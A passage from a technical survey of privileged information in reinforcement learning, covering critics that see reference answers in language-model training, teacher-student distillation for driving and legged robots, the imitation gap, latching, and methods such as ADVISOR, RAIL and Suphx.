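In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, a better-informed critic may have done harm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve at least sometimes. Training ran for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 responses, or about 1,050 attempts per problem. They tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set.

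Giving the critic the reference answers made training reward rise faster. AIME accuracy also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the policy became too specialised in the training problems. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answers improved AIME accuracy.

The decline on AIME shows only that the policy got worse at new problems. It cannot itself be a sign of leaked answers, because the critic never saw the AIME answers. Leakage would mean that the policy had learned answers to the training problems through the critic, beyond what it learned from the reward.

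Ordinary overfitting is the more likely explanation for the decline. Qi and colleagues saw a similar decline with a critic that didn't see the reference answers when they used λ = 0.99, the setting that fitted the training problems fastest. With λ = 1, training was slower and the decline didn't occur. So faster fitting on a very small training set seems to be enough to cause it.

But the experiment doesn't rule out leakage, because the answer-seeing critic was also used with λ = 0.99. At that setting, the weight on the final step's error shrinks by 1% for every token further back. For a token 1,000 places before the end, that weight is about 0.00004, so almost all of the token's advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions. The admissibility condition doesn't cover this use. A critic given the answer 42 might raise its prediction as soon as "42" appears, even if nothing in the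 reasoning supports that answer, and training would then reward the policy for writing "42" early.

The larger experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It used both more problems and a different rule for λ, which adjusts to response length and leaves the final error with about 8% of its weight at the first token. Either change could explain why the decline went away.

Three further tests could separate the explanations:

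- Compare AIME accuracy when the two policies have reached the same training reward, instead of after the same number of rounds. If the accuracies match, the informed critic only made the policy overfit sooner.
- Repeat the experiment with λ = 1. If the earlier peak remains, bootstrapping did not cause it.
- Give the critic a wrong answer to a random tenth of the training problems, while the grader keeps the right one. If the policy then writes those wrong answers more often than a policy trained with an ordinary critic, they must have come through the critic.

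The third test is the most direct, since the reward never favours the planted answers.

Qi and colleagues also tried a task in which a judge marks open-ended responses against a rubric. A critic that saw the rubric predicted the marks better, but the policy did not improve. They suggest the task may have been too easy for the extra accuracy to matter.

### Critics that choose between actions

Some methods let the critic's scores replace the reward for part of training. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write long mathematical proofs. The policy writes 16 continuations of a partly written proof, each up to 10,000 tokens long, and the critic predicts how well each will turn out. Training makes continuations with above-average predictions more likely, although most continuations never receive a final mark. When the policy has solved the problem before,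 the critic also sees a correct solution.

This method reached 20.57% on a set of olympiad problems, against 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. But the critic's errors don't cancel out on average, as a baseline's do. If the critic favours proofs that resemble the solution it has seen, the policy learns to write them. Wen and colleagues therefore use the critic on a problem only after its predictions for that problem have become accurate. In one variant, the policy's score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% over ten training steps without this check, but reached 15.33% with it.

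In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a critic to score actions directly. In their programming task, a policy has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated user about a Python function before writing it. The simulated user bases its replies on reference code that the policy can't see. This hidden information really is missing from the prompt, because a short description doesn't determine every detail of the code.

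The critic sees the reference code and gives each of the policy's messages a score A(h, a, z), where a is the whole message. It learns from pairs of past conversations about the same function, one of which earned more reward than the other. Training adds up the scores in each conversation and raises the total for the higher-reward conversation relative to the other. The policy then writes 16 possible messages for each turn, the critic ranks them, and training makes a message from the top half more likely relative to one from the bottom half.

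The proof for baselines doesn't carry over because the score depends on the token chosen. V(h, z) can be taken outside the sum over possible tokens because it is the same for all of them, but A(h, a, z) changes with each token and has to stay inside. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average policy gradient is correct if A is the exact advantage for the current policy. A learned critic only approximates that advantage, and the training data came from an earlier model.

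Ranking causes another problem, even when the scores are exact. At the fork with two exits, suppose the policy always follows the sign after reading it. If left is good, going left is worth 1, reading the sign 0.8 and going right −1. If right is good, the values of the two guesses are swapped. Reading is worth 0.8 more than either guess on average, but it always ranks second. It therefore beats each guess only half the time, and the rankings don't favor it. With ten exits and one good one, reading would outrank nine of the ten guesses. The programming task is probably closer to this case, since a blind guess at what the user wants will rarely be right.

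Giving the critic the hidden reference code raised the policy's success rate on new programming tasks from 31.2% to 40.4%, and the share of individual tests it passed from 44.0% to 56.8%. A simpler method, which compared whole conversations without a critic, had a success rate of 34.4%, higher than the method using a critic without the code.

### What "unbiased" promises

As at the fork, an unbiased baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but the hidden information still alters each individual update. Suppose a response turns out to be right and earns a reward of 1. Halfway through, an ordinary critic predicts 0.5, so the next token gets an advantage of +0.5. A critic that sees the reference answer can tell that the response is close to it and predicts 0.9, so the same token gets +0.1, and the update is one-fifth the size. Someone who knew the response, its reward and the exact change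 in the weights could work out something about what the critic saw.

These differences can lead to different policies even when two critics produce the same average update, because each update changes the policy that generates the next responses. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that in simple choice problems, the baseline can determine whether learning converges at all. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that, for one family of methods, a baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive rather than less noisy.

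The promise also applies only to the update before it is limited. Most training programs limit how far one update can change a token's probability. In PPO, a standard method, which limit applies depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative. A critic that changes the sign of an advantage can therefore change which limit applies, so the average update after limiting may differ.

Designers also have a reason to give up the guarantee, because doing so can improve results. Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main experiments, but in a side test on Reasoning Gym, lowering it to about 0.9999 clearly improved results with both the ordinary and the privileged critic. At that setting, the final reward provides only about 40% of the signal for the first token of an 8,192-token response, and the rest depends on the critic's predictions.

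## Teachers that see the hidden state, and what their students miss

A privileged teacher gives the policy the action to take, a much stronger signal than the single number a privileged critic gives for each action. Students often learn quickly from this signal where trial and error fails. But a student can only copy what its teacher does, and a teacher that sees the hidden state never has to look for it, so the student doesn't learn to look for it either.

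### Learning to drive by cheating

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, trained a car to drive through a simulated city using one forward-facing camera. They first trained a driver that saw a map of its surroundings from above, with lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians marked on it. This driver learned by copying about four hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. It then taught a second driver, which saw only the camera image, its own speed and a route command such as "turn left". Teacher and student each predicted a few points on the road ahead for the car to steer towards, and training moved the student's points closer to the teacher's.

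Chen and colleagues argue that driving from images combines two hard tasks, learning to see and learning to act. The teacher learns to act without having to see, so the student mainly has to learn to see.

A teacher can also supply examples that recorded driving lacks. A student trained only on good drives has no examples of how to recover from a mistake, so its first small error can take it into situations it has never met. Chen and colleagues therefore let the student drive and computed what the teacher would do in each situation the student reached, a procedure called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). They also computed what the teacher would do under all four possible route commands, including the three the car had not received.

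They tested the parts of the method on routes in a new town and new weather:

| How the camera driver trained | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copying the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Copying the teacher in situations the student reached | 64% |
| Copying the teacher on recorded drives, under all four commands | 96% |
| Copying the teacher in situations the student reached, under all four commands | 100% |

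A teacher that could see the map brought no benefit on recorded drives alone. The teacher helped because the researchers could run it in any situation and under any command.

In 2019 this was a large advance. On a harder benchmark, where serious collisions counted as failures, the student completed 85% of routes in dense traffic, compared with 67% for the best earlier system. It completed only 39% on a newer version of the simulator. Its teacher completed 45%, and the autopilot that had taught the teacher completed 59%, so most of the student's shortfall was already present in its teacher.

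Chen and colleagues also tried a more obvious approach: one network drew the map from the camera image, and another drove by that map. This approach completed between 30% and 65% of routes, depending on the town, the weather and the training data, while the student completed all of them. Images slightly different from the training images led the first network to draw a wrong map, which made the second network fail. The student needed only the information in the image that determined where to steer, not the whole map.

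### Robots that feel the ground

One camera image shows much of what is on the map, but in other tasks a student has to work out the hidden state gradually from its history.

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) applied the two-stage method to a four-legged robot that walks without cameras. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator and received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, and the forces on the feet. The student received only the past two seconds of the robot's movements, measured by sensors in its joints and body. It learned to match the teacher's actions and internal summary of the terrain in situations that the student itself reached. A student network trained by reinforcement learning alone didn't even learn to balance.

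To find out what the student had inferred, Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal activations. When a front foot hit a step, the reconstructed ground ahead of the robot rose, and the robot lifted its foot higher on the next stride. The student had inferred the step from the collision, as the agent at the fork infers the good exit from the sign. The student controller later drove two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

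The student's history covers only ground the robot has already touched. Lee and colleagues concede that the robot will walk off a cliff if told to, and that it walks cautiously because it has to feel its way.

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), made estimating the hidden state a separate step. The method compressed 17 hidden quantities from the simulator, including friction, the weight of the load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers. A walking policy learned to act on these numbers and its own sensor readings. A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. This is possible because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the load and the ground. On the real robot, the same walking policy uses these estimates.

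In simulated tests, the policy succeeded 76.2% of the time with the true values, 73.5% with the estimates, and 52.1% without the estimating network. A policy trained from the start to work without any estimate reached 62.4%. Estimating the 17 original quantities instead of the eight numbers gave only 56.5%, which fits what Chen and colleagues found with the map. Different combinations of load and friction can require the same movement, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart to move correctly.

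Both walking robots get evidence about the ground just by walking on it. Their teachers walk too, so a student that copies its teacher also gets the evidence it needs.

### The method in 2026

NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information*, a page from a robotics course, describes the teacher-student approach as widely used. *ViLoMan* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots that walk while handling objects. The teacher receives the exact state of each object and the future motions the robot is meant to follow. The student has only onboard sensors and trains on situations its own actions lead to. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) trains a similar student with a depth camera, but combines imitation with reward and gradually raises the weight on reward to 90%.

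Some researchers now doubt that robots with cameras need a teacher. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm directly from images by reinforcement learning, using a vision network pretrained on natural images and a critic with access to the simulator's state. With the same amount of computing, they also trained a student to copy a privileged teacher. On the real arm, the directly trained policy inserted a peg in 66.7% of trials, compared with 23.3% for the student, and pushed a block into place in 76.7%, compared with 30.0%.

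Little of this difference seems to come from the teacher's hidden information. In simulations that matched the training conditions, direct training did only 8.6% better in relative terms, and Marangola and colleagues link that gap to hidden information. When they changed the weights, viewpoints or starting positions, the advantage grew to 61%. They conclude that imitation also generalises less well to new conditions, so a student's poor performance doesn't by itself show that its teacher relied too heavily on hidden information.

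### The average of the teacher's actions

When a student can't recover the hidden state, its training loss determines what it learns. Let b(s | h) be the student's belief, the probability it assigns to state s given its history h, and let π_T(a | s) be the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s. The student can't distinguish the states that fit its history, so it has to choose a single set of action probabilities q(a) for all of them.

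The usual imitation loss is cross-entropy, which charges the student −log q(a) whenever the teacher takes action a. After history h, the average charge is

L(q) = −Σ_s b(s | h) Σ_a π_T(a | s) log q(a)

Since q(a) is the same for every s, one can sum over the states first:

L(q) = −Σ_a m(a) log q(a), where m(a) = Σ_s b(s | h) π_T(a | s)

Here m is the average of the teacher's action probabilities, weighted by the belief. The loss equals the entropy of m, which the student can't change, plus the KL divergence of m from q, which is zero when q = m. A student that imitates perfectly therefore takes each action with the teacher's average probability across all the states that fit the student's history. Weihs and colleagues prove the same result and call it policy averaging.

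At the fork with two exits, before anyone reads the sign, each exit is good with probability ½. The teacher always goes left in one state and right in the other, so m is ½ for left, ½ for right and 0 for reading. The student therefore picks a side at random and earns 0 on average instead of 0.8. Its loss stays at 1 bit per episode however long it trains.

More data won't help, and neither will DAgger. An untrained student that acts at random will sometimes read the sign. Its history then includes which exit is good, and the teacher picks that exit, so the student learns to follow the sign. But at the start of the episode the teacher always picks an exit and never the sign, so training makes the student read the sign less and less often.

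If actions are numbers, such as steering angles, designers often use the squared difference as the loss, which the student minimizes by outputting the mean of the teacher's actions. Suppose the teacher turns 90 degrees left for one exit and 90 degrees right for the other. The mean is 0, so the student walks straight into the wall between the exits, which the teacher would never do. The estimates in Rapid Motor Adaptation are averaged in the same way. If half a second of walking is consistent with both ice and wet grass, the estimating network averages each of its eight outputs across the two surfaces, and the robot walks as if on something in between. This is usually harmless for friction, because an intermediate value calls for an intermediate gait.

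### The imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and what the student learns by imitating it. In their example, a goal is hidden at one end of a corridor. A sensible agent that can't see the goal walks to one end and turns round if it isn't there. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, so a student that imitates the teacher steps left and right at random until an end comes into view.

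An experiment in a two-dimensional version of this task varied how far the teacher could see while keeping the student's view the same. Each combination was used to train 25 students, each tested on 200 episodes. Students whose teachers saw exactly as far as they did were close to optimal. Teachers that saw even slightly further produced much slower students, though the largest differences in view did not always produce the slowest. Since the teachers that saw further were themselves better at the task, this is strong evidence that the mismatch in information made their students slower.

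In Poisoned Doors, one door has a fixed code and gives a reward of 1, while opening any other door is a gamble. With N doors, a perfect imitator opens one of the N − 1 uncoded doors at random and earns −2(N − 3)/(N − 1) on average, or about −0.67 with four doors. In the experiment, imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0, and combinations of the two scored −0.17. The combinations did worse than reinforcement learning alone because a student that starts by imitating has to stop gambling and then find the code by chance. Only methods that limited imitation to actions the student could reproduce reached 1.

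Weihs and colleagues designed both of these tasks to show the gap, but results on two of their more realistic tasks suggest the same thing. In one, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal and has to navigate a building to reach it. Imitation succeeded in 76.7% of episodes and reinforcement learning in 79.0%. In the other, the agent has to find an object of a given type, such as a chair, without knowing where it is. Imitation succeeded in 13.6% of episodes and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. The tasks use different simulators and training budgets, so the comparison is rough, but imitation did far worse than reinforcement learning only on the task that requires a search.

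Meher, He and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Racing the Clock*. A simulated robot had to find as many objects of one type as it could in a limited number of steps. One teacher knew where every object was and only had to plan a route. Another knew only the rooms it had already seen, what was visible through their doorways, and which types of room usually contain such objects, so it had to search. The researchers trained the same vision-and-language model on each teacher's demonstrations, with matched scenes and identical training settings.

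The all-knowing teacher found more objects than the searching teacher, but its student did worse than the searching teacher's student. With 2,000 steps in homes they had never seen, the two students found 65.5% and 72.7% of the reachable objects, respectively. The student of a simple teacher that headed for unexplored areas found 68.5%. The test covered only ten homes, but the searching teacher's student also came first at every smaller step limit. Training with the all-knowing teacher still helped considerably, as the model had found only 44.8% beforehand. That teacher never demonstrated a search, but it could teach the student to move efficiently and to approach objects in view.

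The skill a student misses can be as simple as turning to look around. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a grid world where the teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells and walks to the goal without ever turning. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn frequently to avoid walking into obstacles, which the teacher never demonstrates.

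### When the history is enough

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, set out a condition under which a student can safely copy a teacher that sees the state. They call it the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the full history leaves only one possible state at every step.

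The condition covers worlds where each observation can occur in only one state, and worlds where the last k observations and actions always reveal the state. For such worlds, Cai and colleagues train the teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true state, and use the simulator's record of true states to learn a decoder, a function that works out each new state from the previous state, the action and the observation. The student applies the decoder step by step to its history, then does what the teacher would do in the decoded state. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the chance of any decoding error in an episode of H steps is at most ε, the student earns at most Hε less than the teacher.

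With access to the true states during training, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without that access, it grows exponentially with k in some worlds where the last k observations reveal the state. So the hidden information can greatly reduce the amount of training needed, although the finished student doesn't need it.

The fork violates the condition, because the agent's first view of it fits both states. The walking robots probably violate it too, since a robot can't determine the friction of ground it hasn't touched. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. A student can do well without identifying the exact state if the teacher would act almost the same in every state that remains possible, or if a short period of wrong actions does little harm.

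When the history leaves real doubt about the hidden state, imitation can fail even with unlimited data. Cai and colleagues prove this with one-step problems that have two states, two observations and two actions. They measure how informative an observation is with a number γ, which is 1 when the observation reveals the state and near 0 when it reveals almost nothing. For any ε and γ between 0 and 1, they construct a problem where the student earns at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4 less than the best policy with the same observations.

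A choice about carrying an umbrella shows how this can happen. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the teacher knows which is coming. In rain, carrying an umbrella is worth 1 and going without is worth 0. In dry weather, carrying it is worth 0.98 and going without is worth 1. The teacher carries it only when it will rain, so a student that can't see the forecast carries it half the time and earns 0.745 on average. Always carrying it would earn 0.99. The difference, 0.245, matches the formula for ε = 0.02 as γ approaches 0.

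The student loses reward because it has not learned caution. It has no way to find out more about the weather in this problem, so the loss doesn't come from failing to gather information. The teacher's actions show which choice is better in each state but not how much better, so a student that averages them gives a trivial inconvenience the same weight as getting soaked.

Privileged critics don't have this problem, because they pass on how much reward each action brings. Cai and colleagues find a different weakness in worlds where γ is above 0 but the history may never determine the state. The ordinary method updates the policy only on histories the agent has just experienced, so the number of episodes it needs can grow faster than any polynomial, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. Their own version learns an approximate belief about the state for each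 short sequence of recent observations and actions, averages the critic's values over that belief, and updates the policy for all such sequences at once. It needs only a polynomial number of episodes, though its computing time grows somewhat faster than a polynomial.

This guarantee doesn't extend to the fork, because the first view there is the same in both states, so γ is 0. A critic that sees both the history and the state still scores reading the sign 0.8 higher than not reading it, but copying the teacher never encourages the student to read it.

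### Recordings of someone who knew more

The average a student learns depends on its belief about the state, and a student trained on recordings can get this belief wrong. In recordings of human driving, for example, the driver sees more than the car's sensors do. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, perhaps for a pedestrian the sensors missed, so a student can learn to predict braking from past braking. When it later brakes by chance, it treats its own braking as a sign that there is something to brake for, and keeps braking.

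Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call this latching, and cite earlier reports of it with steering, braking and accelerating. They analyse it in a game with five levers. In each episode one lever, c, is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull the player receives feedback on whether the lever was correct, but the feedback is sometimes wrong. Let aᵢ be the lever pulled on turn i and oᵢ the feedback. In a recording of the expert, both are evidence about c:

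P(c | h) ∝ P(c) × Πᵢ P_expert(aᵢ | c) × P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

When the student plays, its own pulls are not evidence about c, because it chose them without knowing c. Its estimate of c should therefore leave out the factor P_expert(aᵢ | c), but a student trained only on recordings includes it.

Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and the feedback is right 70% of the time. The student guesses a lever and gets negative feedback. The correct calculation lowers the probability that this lever is correct from 20% to about 10%. With the extra factor, the probability rises to 89%, because an expert would hardly ever have pulled a wrong lever. Each pull multiplies the lever's odds against any other lever by 76, while negative feedback divides them by only 2.3. The student therefore keeps pulling the same lever regardless of the feedback, and is right in only one episode in five.

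Swamy and colleagues found this in their simulations, where such students were still repeating their first guess after 2,000 pulls. They also found sharp thresholds, where a small change in feedback quality decided whether the student recovered. If the expert is right 95% of the time, the feedback has to be right about 99% of the time to outweigh the false evidence. A less reliable expert makes recovery easier, because its choices reveal less about the correct lever. Students that learned from the expert's choices in situations the students themselves had reached matched the expert's accuracy whenever the feedback contained any information.

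The effect also appeared with neural networks. In two simulated running tasks, the expert knew a target speed that the student did not. In one, the student saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it saw the target speed only after 200 steps. Giving students their last five observations and actions, which should have made the task easier, worsened the performance of those trained on recordings but not of those trained with DAgger. There were only four runs of each setup, but the direction of the results agrees with the theory.

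*Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an assembly robot. Training on situations the student had reached raised its success at inserting a peg by 2.7 percentage points when its estimate of the target position was exact, and by 18.1 points when the estimate had a typical error of 10 mm. The more the student has to correct its own mistakes, the more it seems to need examples of doing so. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory of Swamy and colleagues to hidden information that changes within an episode.

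DAgger fixes latching, but it can't teach the student actions that the teacher never takes. In the lever game, every pull brings feedback, so the student learns about the hidden state just by playing. The result of Swamy and colleagues requires that the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and that early mistakes can be corrected. Neither condition holds at the fork for a student that walks through the first exit it picks.

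### What does get through

When the hidden state changes with each episode, the student usually fails because it hasn't learned to search, take precautions or discount its own guesses. It can't have learned a secret about the episode it is in, because that episode's hidden state was drawn after training ended.

Averaging does pass on how often each state occurred in training. Suppose the left exit is good in 70% of training episodes. The teacher then goes left 70% of the time, and so does its student, so anyone who watches the student long enough can work out the figure. The student earns only 0.16 on average this way, but it would earn 0.4 by always going left and 0.8 by reading the sign.

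Most robots are meant to learn such frequencies in training, like how slippery floors usually are. But learning them reveals a secret if the hidden fact was the same in every training episode and someone wanted to keep it from the policy.

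## Training teachers that students can imitate

A student can't copy a decision that depends on something it can't find out. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) suggests either adding sensors or having the student learn a response that works without the missing fact. If designers can't add sensors, they can change the student's loss, the teacher's reward or the teacher's inputs.

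### Copying only where copying works

Weihs and colleagues leave the teacher as it is and change the student's loss. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary student by imitation alone, and uses it to measure how well anyone with the student's view could copy the teacher. In state s, the real student's loss is

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reward loss, where w(s) = exp(−α × KL)

Here KL is the divergence of the teacher from the auxiliary student, and α controls how fast the weight on imitation falls as the divergence grows.

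Before reading the sign at the fork with two exits, the auxiliary student picks a side at random. Its divergence from the teacher is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats (the unit the formula uses), so with α = 4 the weight on imitation is 1/16. The real student therefore learns this first step almost entirely from reward, which favours reading the sign. After reading it, the auxiliary student can match the teacher exactly, so the weight is 1 and the real student learns by imitation to walk through the correct exit.

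In the building-navigation task where the robot is given its goal's coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, at least nine percentage points more than reward or imitation alone. In the object search, it was well ahead of reward alone after a tenth of the training (22.7% against 11.1%) but slightly behind by the end (29.9% against 31.6%). This is roughly what one would expect, because where the student can't imitate the teacher, ADVISOR becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and the student has to learn how to search by itself.

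The weight can also be misleading when one hidden state is more common than the other. Suppose left is good in 80% of episodes. The auxiliary student goes left 80% of the time, so with α = 4 the weight on imitation is 0.8⁴ = 0.41 when left is good and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 when right is good. Imitation therefore pushes the student fairly strongly to go left and almost not at all to go right, even though always going left earns 0.6 and reading the sign earns 0.8. Weihs and colleagues discuss distances that compare all the states that look alike to the student, which could avoid this problem, but their experiments use the simpler distance.

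### Charging the teacher for being hard to copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train teacher and student together and change what the teacher is rewarded for. They start from a known bound on how much less the student can earn than the teacher:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2√2 × r_max × √ε / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, and r_max is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. The teacher diverges from the student by at most ε on average over the states the teacher visits. A teacher that is easier to copy has a smaller ε and a smaller possible gap.

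The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, no two policies can differ by more than 200 in total reward, yet an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of about 2,800. The bound falls below 200 only when ε is under 0.00005. It therefore supports making the teacher easier to copy, but designers can't use it to decide how much of the teacher's reward to give up for that.

The method subtracts λ × KL from the teacher's reward at every step, where the designer chooses λ. This discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student can't imitate it. A second term directly moves the teacher's action probabilities towards the student's. Computing the KL divergence would normally require simulating a camera image for every step, which is slow, so a third network learns to predict the student's response from the teacher's inputs.

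At the fork, a teacher that walks straight to the good exit now earns 1 − 0.69λ, because its student can only guess which exit is good. A teacher that reads the sign first earns 0.8, because its student can copy every step. Reading the sign therefore earns more when λ exceeds about 0.29. This comparison assumes the student has had time to learn from the teacher. A student that has never seen an example of reading the sign gives that action almost no probability, so at first the penalty also discourages the teacher from reading it.

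Messikommer and colleagues show the penalty's intended effect in a maze where the teacher can tell a safe path from lava and the student can't. A teacher trained without the penalty took the path, and its student failed. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the whole maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

They also trained a simulated drone to avoid pillars using a camera. The student succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 5% for plain imitation, 8% for DAgger and 30–35% for three methods that adapt to the student in other ways. The teacher had learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, though it didn't need to do so for itself. But the same system reached 38% without the penalty and the pull, and the difference could be due to chance because each version had only three training runs. The evidence is stronger for a robot arm opening a drawer, where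 success over five runs averaged 88% with the penalty and the pull and 61% without them. (The 88% is from the paper's table; its text gives 77%.) Removing only the pull lowered success to 47%, and removing only the penalty lowered it to 74%.

### Pulling the teacher back after every step

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, also train the two together, but never let the teacher get far ahead. Each round has four steps:

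1. The teacher plays, using its privileged information.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the teacher slightly.
3. The student learns to match the improved teacher.
4. The program resets the teacher to the student's policy, so that it again acts the same way in all states that look alike to the student.

At the fork, suppose the student starts by choosing evenly between left, right and the sign, and always follows the sign after reading it. The average value of its choices is (1 − 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.27. In step 2, each action's probability changes in proportion to how far its value is above or below this average:

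| | Go left | Go right | Read the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is good | +0.73 | −1.27 | +0.53 |
| Right is good | −1.27 | +0.73 | +0.53 |
| Average, which the student copies | −0.27 | −0.27 | +0.53 |

The student still averages over the two states, but here the average favours reading the sign. This is because a small improvement reflects how much each alternative is worth, which a fully trained teacher's choices do not. Likewise, in the umbrella example, the teacher's strong push towards the umbrella in rain outweighs its weak push against it in dry weather.

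Li and colleagues prove that, if each step is exact, the student's policy changes just as it would under a standard form of reinforcement learning applied directly to the student. This removes the imitation gap, but it also means that the teacher can't lead the student to a policy that direct reinforcement learning wouldn't reach. The benefit has to come from less noisy learning, since the teacher learns from the difficult reward signal and the student only has to copy the teacher.

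In practice, the method lets the teacher stay slightly ahead of the student. On simulated robots with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, both main versions of the method generally beat reinforcement learning with a privileged critic, which beat copying a fully trained teacher. ADVISOR did no better on these robots than reinforcement learning without a teacher. The method also did well on most of 15 memory games, but on one hard counting game it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. The student's memory couldn't hold enough of the past to match the teacher, and the allowed lead was large enough for the teacher to become permanently better than the student could be.

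### Removing what only the teacher can see

A more direct approach is to filter the teacher's input. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* introduced such a filter in May 2026, and Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, developed it further. It works as follows:

1. The teacher plays, and the simulator saves the teacher's view and the student's view of each moment.
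2. Two networks called encoders, one for each view, convert the views into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training makes the two embeddings of the same moment similar and those of different moments dissimilar.
3. Two further loss terms bring matching embeddings even closer together and discourage changes to the encoders that would alter the policy's current behaviour.
4. The program freezes the encoders and trains the policy by reinforcement learning on the teacher's embeddings.
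5. After training, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's. The policy stays the same, so there is no separate imitation stage.

The matching in step 2 is what removes the private information. For a teacher embedding zᵢ and the student embeddings uⱼ in the same batch, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · uⱼ / τ) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. In a task called Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher sees which. The student's first view is the same in all four cases, so its embedding is too. If the teacher's embedding changed with the goal, it would move away from its match and the loss would rise.

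Training the encoders on reward would have the opposite effect, because knowing the goal would help the teacher get more reward, so step 4 freezes them. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward adjust the encoders as well, the teacher still solved Corners every time, but its student's success fell from 100% to 28%. With the encoders frozen, a separate network predicted the goal from the teacher's first embedding with 25.4% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the agent's position, which both views contain, perfectly.

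The experiments compared methods on Corners and three other tasks, with five training runs each. TunnelVision is the grid world where the student sees only three neighbouring cells. In CollectHealth, the student searches a room for boxes using a camera, while the teacher knows where they are. In QuarterCheetah, a simulated robot runs as fast as it can, and the student sees only half of each image.

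| How the student trained | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a fixed teacher | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| Copying it in situations the student reached | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

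When the researchers gave students the information they had lacked, all the imitation methods came close to their teachers, so missing information explains most of the failures. In this comparison, the penalty in Student-Informed Teacher Training also lowered the teacher's own performance. Its QuarterCheetah teacher scored 963, compared with 2,187 for a teacher trained without the penalty.

In both grid worlds, a student trained by plain reinforcement learning, with no teacher, did as well as one trained with RAIL, so RAIL's filtered teacher only avoided a problem that the other teachers had caused. RAIL did better than plain reinforcement learning only in the tasks with images.

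There is no proof that RAIL's filter removes all private information, and the test for leftover information covered only the simplest task. RAIL also needs paired views of the same moments, which a simulator can supply but separate recordings usually can't. Nothing in the matching loss preserves information that only the student can see, which might be useful. It is unclear which design choices matter most. Replacing RAIL's partly shared encoder with two separate ones cut success in TunnelVision to 60%, but the May version reported 100% there with separate encoders.

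### Taking the extra inputs away gradually

An older approach uses one policy as both teacher and student. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) trained Suphx to play Japanese Mahjong, where a player typically faces more than 10⁴⁸ possible arrangements of unseen tiles. They first trained a version that saw every tile. Copying it didn't work well, so they kept training it while randomly blanking out the tiles a player couldn't see, more and more often, until it saw none of them.

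Training after the hidden information was fully withdrawn was unstable and brought no further improvement until the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth and discarded examples where the policy had changed too much. With equal amounts of training, the program that started with the hidden information ranked higher than one that never had it. The finished system reached a long-run rank of 8.74 on a popular Mahjong site, compared with 7.46 for top human players, though it also used other new techniques. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, fading out the privileged teacher's signal near the end of training.

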